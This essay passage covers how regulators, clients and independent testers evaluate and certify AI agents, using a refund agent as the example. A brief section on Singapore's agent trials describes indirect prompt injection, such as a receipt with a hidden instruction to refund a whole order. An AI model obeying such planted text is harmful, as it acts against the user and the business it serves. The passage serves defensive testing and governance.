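The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in the UK, has little reason to inspect an agent that handles kettle refunds, but it might take an interest if the agent also arranged loans for customers buying kettles. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) points out that a product can start by presenting information and later gain functions that need authorisation. The shop should therefore check its legal position whenever the "permitted actions" row changes.

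The FCA has long said it will not introduce rules specifically for AI, which has left firms to work out how the existing rules apply. Its guidance of 19 October, *AI in financial services* (2026), gives examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision, work with industry and testing schemes. In LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins says the guidance concentrates on three areas: the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience, meaning the ability to keep services going when something breaks. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and to be ready to prove how they meet the FCA's expectations.

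Firms have a practical reason to prepare for tougher supervision and enforcement. According to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, lawyers expect both because the FCA has detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies.

The Mills Review, which the FCA launched in January 2026 to study the effects of advanced AI on retail finance, also gives testing a central place. According to Freshfields (2026), another law firm, the review calls for controls on data quality, testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. Freshfields concludes that better models increase the need for controls. That seems right where firms delegate more to better models. A shop that raises its agent's limit from $100 to $1,000 because the new model makes half as many mistakes could still lose five times as much money.

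The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, deals with agents directly. Albu reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an agent whether they built it or bought it. The FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls can manage those risks as they arise and under stress. A good test record already covers autonomy and risks. To cover controls, the shop would need to test them as well as the agent, for example by measuring how quickly staff can stop all refunds during a busy hour.

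The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. Albu says a firm should be able to answer questions such as how it knows it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, and how the customer gets help when something goes wrong. Few test suites cover these questions. The shop could add tasks in which a customer's agent asks for a refund to a different card, or accepts store credit without the customer's authorisation.

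### AI Live Testing

The FCA also runs AI Live Testing, in which firms try out AI applications in real markets with support from the regulator's staff and from Advai, a London company that specialises in automated AI testing. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* notes that the scheme is voluntary and that firms compete for places.

The FCA's first group of firms included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The second has eight firms, among them Barclays, Experian and UBS, which began testing in April and are due to finish by the end of the year (FCA, 2026). Their projects include checks for money laundering and agentic payments, in which an agent starts a payment for a customer. The FCA has promised an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027 (*AI Live Testing*, 2025). Even if it is favourable, it will describe only firms that volunteered and were selected,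 and these are probably better prepared than most.

Until then, the main published material is the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025). It collects the opinions of 67 organisations, including 52 that the FCA does not regulate, such as consultancies, technology companies and universities. Some of these sell AI or advice about it, so their enthusiasm for more testing is less informative than their practical complaints.

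Respondents reported that a model's behaviour in use can differ greatly from the behaviour that the firm validated. They also did not know what score is good enough, such as whether 90 percent accuracy is acceptable or a firm needs 95, and whether a model only has to match the staff it replaces or must do much better. One firm had noticed that managers expect an AI system to be almost perfect even when it already does better than a person reasonably could. The shop can avoid some of this argument by measuring its clerks the same way as its agent. If the clerks make 15 wrong refunds in 10,000 requests, a limit of ten for the agent is an improvement that everyone can understand.

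Respondents were harshest about models from outside suppliers. They said that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to disclose known biases or margins of error, and that suppliers update large models without telling users. Some firms therefore use only models they have built themselves, which gives them more insight into the models but rules out the strongest ones for most companies. Testing the finished agent avoids part of the problem, because a grader can check the refunds table without knowing how the model works.

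Respondents also wanted their dealings with the testing scheme kept separate from ordinary supervision. Firms are more likely to look hard for failures if finding one doesn't start an investigation. But customers benefit when the regulator acts on what it learns, and a scheme that keeps every failure private does little to protect them.

### Singapore's three trials of agents

From August 2025, Google and three Singapore agencies spent about four months testing computer-use agents in the country's public services. These agents operate websites through the screen as a person would. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore reported the results in *AI Agents* on 20 May 2026.

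In the first trial, an agent checked government websites for faults. The testers had planted inactive pages, leftover filler text and links to the wrong version of a site, and the agent correctly identified them. Planting the faults meant the testers knew what the agent should find, but a buyer would also want to know how often it flagged pages that had no faults.

The second trial used agents to test the safety of other AI software, such as chatbots, before the government deployed it. The participants judged that agents could do this reliably on a large scale, in several languages and formats, and with much less manual work, though they acknowledged that the method made some errors. Errors matter more here than in an ordinary task, because if a testing agent misses a fault, another system goes live with that fault. The shop would have to calibrate such an agent against people, just as it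 does its model grader.

In the third trial, which came closest to the refund agent's work, an agent guided applicants and social workers through complicated applications for social assistance. Mistakes and omissions in these applications normally lead to calls and follow-up work. The participants concluded that agents could reduce the need for helplines and in-person help. However, showing that an agent can guide somebody through a form does not establish how many eligible people would receive the right payment.

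The trials also revealed security risks, most prominently indirect prompt injection, in which text on a page or in a document tricks the agent into doing something its user did not ask for. In the shop's case, a customer could attach a receipt containing a hidden instruction to refund the whole order. Another weakness was the agent's reliance on screenshots, which may not be accurate enough for pages crowded with information.

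The participants recommend that a person approve riskier actions in advance. Staff can review less risky actions afterwards if those actions are reversible and the customer has some means of redress. The shop could therefore let the agent refund $38 and have staff check a sample of refunds the next day, but a person should first approve any change to the customer's bank details.

### Testing under the EU AI Act

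In the EU, unlike in Britain and Singapore, a law sets out when and how companies may test AI on the public. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The shop can therefore run its isolated sandbox without asking an AI regulator for permission. Other EU law still applies, including data protection law if the tests use real conversations. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

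Most of the Act's demanding rules concern high-risk systems. These include systems used for certain purposes, such as hiring, education and access to essential services, and AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product. A refund agent normally falls outside both groups. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, makes clear that a system intended only to assist users or make a service more efficient has no safety function. The shop would still have to tell people they are dealing with an AI system.

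Its position would change if the agent began to decide who may buy a $900 oven on credit, because the Act treats most assessments of creditworthiness as high-risk. The amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 gives companies longer to prepare. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the main duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. According to the amendment, technical standards and national arrangements for assessing compliance were late. For now, companies know that they will have to prove compliance but not exactly which tests will count.

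A regulatory sandbox can reduce that uncertainty. Under Chapter VI of the Act, a participating company can ask for written proof of what it did, and the authority writes an exit report on the results. Neither document certifies that the system is safe, but other authorities must take both into account favourably when they assess compliance. A participant that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines, although it remains liable to anyone it harms. The British and Singaporean schemes offer less than this.

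Access to these sandboxes may take time, as the law firm CMS notes that member states now have until 2 August 2027 to establish them. Smaller companies keep their priority access. The EU's AI Office may also set up its own sandbox. NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act is already changing* says this sandbox is for systems covered by Article 75(1) of the Act. Broadly, these are systems that the AI Office supervises itself, such as products that a model developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

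Some companies can test on the public without joining a regulatory sandbox. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains that the Act originally allowed this for certain systems that are high-risk because of their purpose. For the credit agent, the shop would submit a testing plan to the authority and, as a rule, get informed consent from participants. The trial could last six months and be extended once for another six. The shop would have to be able to reverse or disregard the agent's decisions.

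The amendment adds a similar route for products such as cars, aircraft and trains. *Article 60a* lets each member state decide whether to allow such trials. A state that allows them must notify the European Commission of its framework, and the company and the authority must agree on a testing plan. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* (2026) reports that the new testing provisions apply from 2 August 2026, more than a year before the main duties for high-risk systems begin, so a company can collect evidence before it needs it.

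### Acceptance tests on the client's own cases

Business clients, unlike regulators, want to know how an agent will handle their own cases. Suppose a furniture retailer with 200 refund requests a day wants to use the shop's agent. Its sofas arrive in three parcels, its return period is 14 days, and it deducts a collection fee from each refund. The retailer can learn little from the shop's 30,000 clean runs about how the agent will handle these refunds.

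The retailer needs an **acceptance test**, which a buyer runs before it agrees to use a product. It could work as follows:

1. The retailer picks 350 recent requests at random and removes identifying details. Its staff add 50 difficult cases.
2. Two of its experts agree on the correct outcome of each case before the agent sees any of them.
3. The retailer gives the shop 50 of the random cases so that it can set up the agent, and keeps the rest secret.
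4. It runs the agent in a copy of its own order system and grades the resulting records.
5. It reports the random and difficult cases separately.

If the agent handles all 300 secret random cases correctly, the retailer can expect fewer than two failures a day. If it fails some and the shop fixes the failures, the retailer has to draw new cases. The retailer should also include requests that the agent must refuse, because a supplier who wants the sale has a reason to make the agent agreeable, and the retailer pays for every improper refund.

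### Independent testers

Many clients lack the staff for such a test. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a 2025 pilot in which Singapore tried to create a market for outside help by pairing 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications tested came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare, and did jobs such as summarising documents and answering questions.

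Deployers cared most about accuracy and robustness, industry-specific rules, and harmful content. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in public-facing applications. Most wrote their own test cases, and many added simulations or deliberate attacks to find edge cases. They usually had people or language models grade the results, and many warned that model graders need careful controls. The pilot's advice also includes inspecting the steps between input and output, and describes this as necessary for agents.

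These experiences fit the refund agent's tests well, but they are weak evidence about independent agents. Twelve of the 17 applications served only internal users, and 12 had a person involved in the process. An error is easier to catch in a summary that an employee reads before using it than in a false promise to a customer.

Participants asked for four things afterwards:

- more sharing of good practice
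- industry standards for what to test and how
- an accreditation scheme for testers
- more automation

The request for accreditation shows that buyers have trouble judging the testers too. When a testing firm finds no faults, the agent may be excellent or the firm may have tested it badly. A client can check the firm's work by giving it an agent with ten planted faults, such as never checking who owns an order, and counting how many the firm reports.

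The follow-on scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025. The company or its tester supplies the technical environment, and the government runs no tests. Each exercise lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study or report, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The published details don't have to include the results, so a buyer may learn from a case study how a company tested its application but not how well it did. Clients should therefore ask the supplier for the tester's full report.

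Testers also have commercial interests. IMDA and AI Verify Foundation allow them to use the scheme to find customers, and the company under test may pay their fees, partly with public money. A tester that hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The furniture retailer can reduce this conflict by choosing the tester itself and making sure the fee doesn't depend on the result.

Outside testing can be useful to the company that pays for it. Standard Chartered, a British bank, took part in the pilot that Andrews describes in *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives* (2025). Its group chief data officer, Mohammed Rahim, said the exercise let the bank compare its approach with that of outside parties and evaluate its model systematically. In autumn 2025, the bank's application was still in its own pilot stage while the bank applied what it had learned.

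### What a certificate covers

Accreditation confirms that a tester is competent, while **certification** confirms that a product or an organisation meets a published standard. Buyers easily confuse product certificates with organisational ones. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate under it can show that the shop assigns responsibilities and reviews risks, but not that version 1.4 of its agent pays the right refunds.

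Certifying an agent's performance is harder because the standard would have to specify the tasks, the graders and the acceptable failure rate. A standard broad enough for every customer-service agent would probably not cover the furniture retailer's collection fee. Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, hopes that companies in the scheme will develop informal standards that can later become formal ones. For now, even regulators that join as observers are not expected to offer participants regulatory certainty.

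When a supplier presents a certificate, the client should ask which version of the agent it covers, what the agent was allowed to do during the tests, and who chose the test cases. If the certified agent could only answer questions, the certificate is no evidence about an agent that can pay refunds.

### Contract terms and insurance

A contract can keep the test evidence useful after the sale. The furniture retailer could require notice before any change to the model, the right to repeat its acceptance test, access to traces, and prompt warning of serious failures at other clients. The contract also needs to define failure in terms a grader can check, such as the number of orders whose refunds differ from what the policy allows, because the two sides could disagree about what "reasonable accuracy" means.

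A limit on failures has to allow for chance. Suppose the contract permits one wrong refund per 1,000 requests, and the retailer handles 6,000 requests a month. A supplier that exactly meets the limit will average six wrong refunds a month, but will have seven or more in about 39 percent of months, so a penalty that starts at seven would often punish a supplier for bad luck. If the penalty starts at 12, that supplier will trigger it in only about 2 percent of months, while a supplier with twice the permitted rate will trigger it in about half.

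The retailer and the agent's supplier must also decide who pays for the agent's errors. The supplier can improve the agent, but the retailer controls the order records and the wording of the refund policy. A fair contract could make the supplier pay for errors that it can reproduce in the sandbox with correct records, and the retailer pay for errors caused by incorrect records. This works only if both sides keep the traces.

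Insurers need to know how often failures happen, what each one costs, and whether many can happen at once. They can estimate the first two fairly well from the shop's record. Ten wrong refunds a day of up to $100 each would cost at most $365,000 a year. But if a new version approved every request, the shop could lose up to $1 million in a day. An insurer that covers many users of the same agent could receive all their claims together, so it can't rely on good months at one client to offset bad ones at another.

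More trials of the current version would do little to reduce this danger. A daily limit on total refunds, set outside the agent, would help much more. The shop should also read its insurance policies closely, since coverage for hacking or professional mistakes may not extend to a payment the agent made in error when no one attacked it.

### Whether test evidence earns trust

Many of the FCA's respondents believed that visible testing would create trust. Experiments suggest that test results affect trust, whether or not the model deserves it. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach asked people to make predictions, showed them a model's predictions and let them revise their own. The researchers varied the model's stated accuracy on test data and the accuracy people observed. Both affected how much people trusted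 the model, and the effect of the stated accuracy could change once people had seen how the model performed.

The participants could correct a misleading figure because they found out when the model was wrong. The customer with the cracked kettle got no such feedback. In the Carnegie Mellon study, people's ratings barely depended on whether the agent had passed. A business client that relies only on customer satisfaction may therefore keep trusting an agent that often fails.

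*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites with a trust seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer at the time, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little to verify applicants, so its seal was easy to get and appealed most to sites that needed to reassure visitors. Seals from BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, had some positive value.

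Neither study involved companies buying AI agents, and professional buyers can ask harder questions than visitors to a website. Still, Edelman's result suggests that buyers can usefully test any certificate by asking how many applicants fail, because a certificate that nobody ever fails to get shows only that the supplier applied.

### Objections to relying on a pass

Critics of test evidence object that suppliers choose their own tests. A supplier can leave out certain cases, such as gift cards, stop testing after a good batch, or publish the best of several scores. Writing the release rule before testing makes this harder, and test cases the client keeps secret make it harder still. A supplier can still choose which clients to mention afterwards, so a buyer should ask how many acceptance tests the agent has failed and how many it has passed.

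Certificates and test records also go out of date. An expiry date only partly solves this, because the supplier may change the model before then. The shop can use its contract with the supplier to require notice of such changes.

Over-reliance may be the most serious objection because good test results can cause it. Once the agent has passed 30,000 runs, the shop may cut the staff who review its work. The agent's failure rate stays the same, but the agent becomes more dangerous because fewer people are looking for failures. Putting the residual risk at the top of the record may help a little, but making the release conditional on the checks that the safety case assumes is more effective. For example, if the nightly comparison of promised and actual refunds stops, the approval should lapse and staff should take over.

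All three objections are weaker when suppliers publish forecasts and score them after release, as OpenAI has done for ChatGPT. In its record, the shop forecast at most one false refund report a day, which allows 90 over 90 days and 900,000 requests. If the nightly check finds 40, the tests were a sound guide to the risk, but if it finds 400, they were flawed, however carefully the shop ran them.

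A supplier with many releases can build a track record. If it publishes 20 upper limits on failure rates at 95 percent confidence, the live rates would exceed about one of them by chance. If they exceed six, clients should stop believing the supplier's limits. A supplier could protect its reputation by setting very high limits that the live rates will never exceed, so clients should also check how close the limits were to the live rates.

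The supplier usually counts the failures against which its forecast is scored, so if it stops looking for them, the forecast will appear too high. The furniture retailer should therefore check a random sample of conversations against its own records each month and compare its count with the supplier's.
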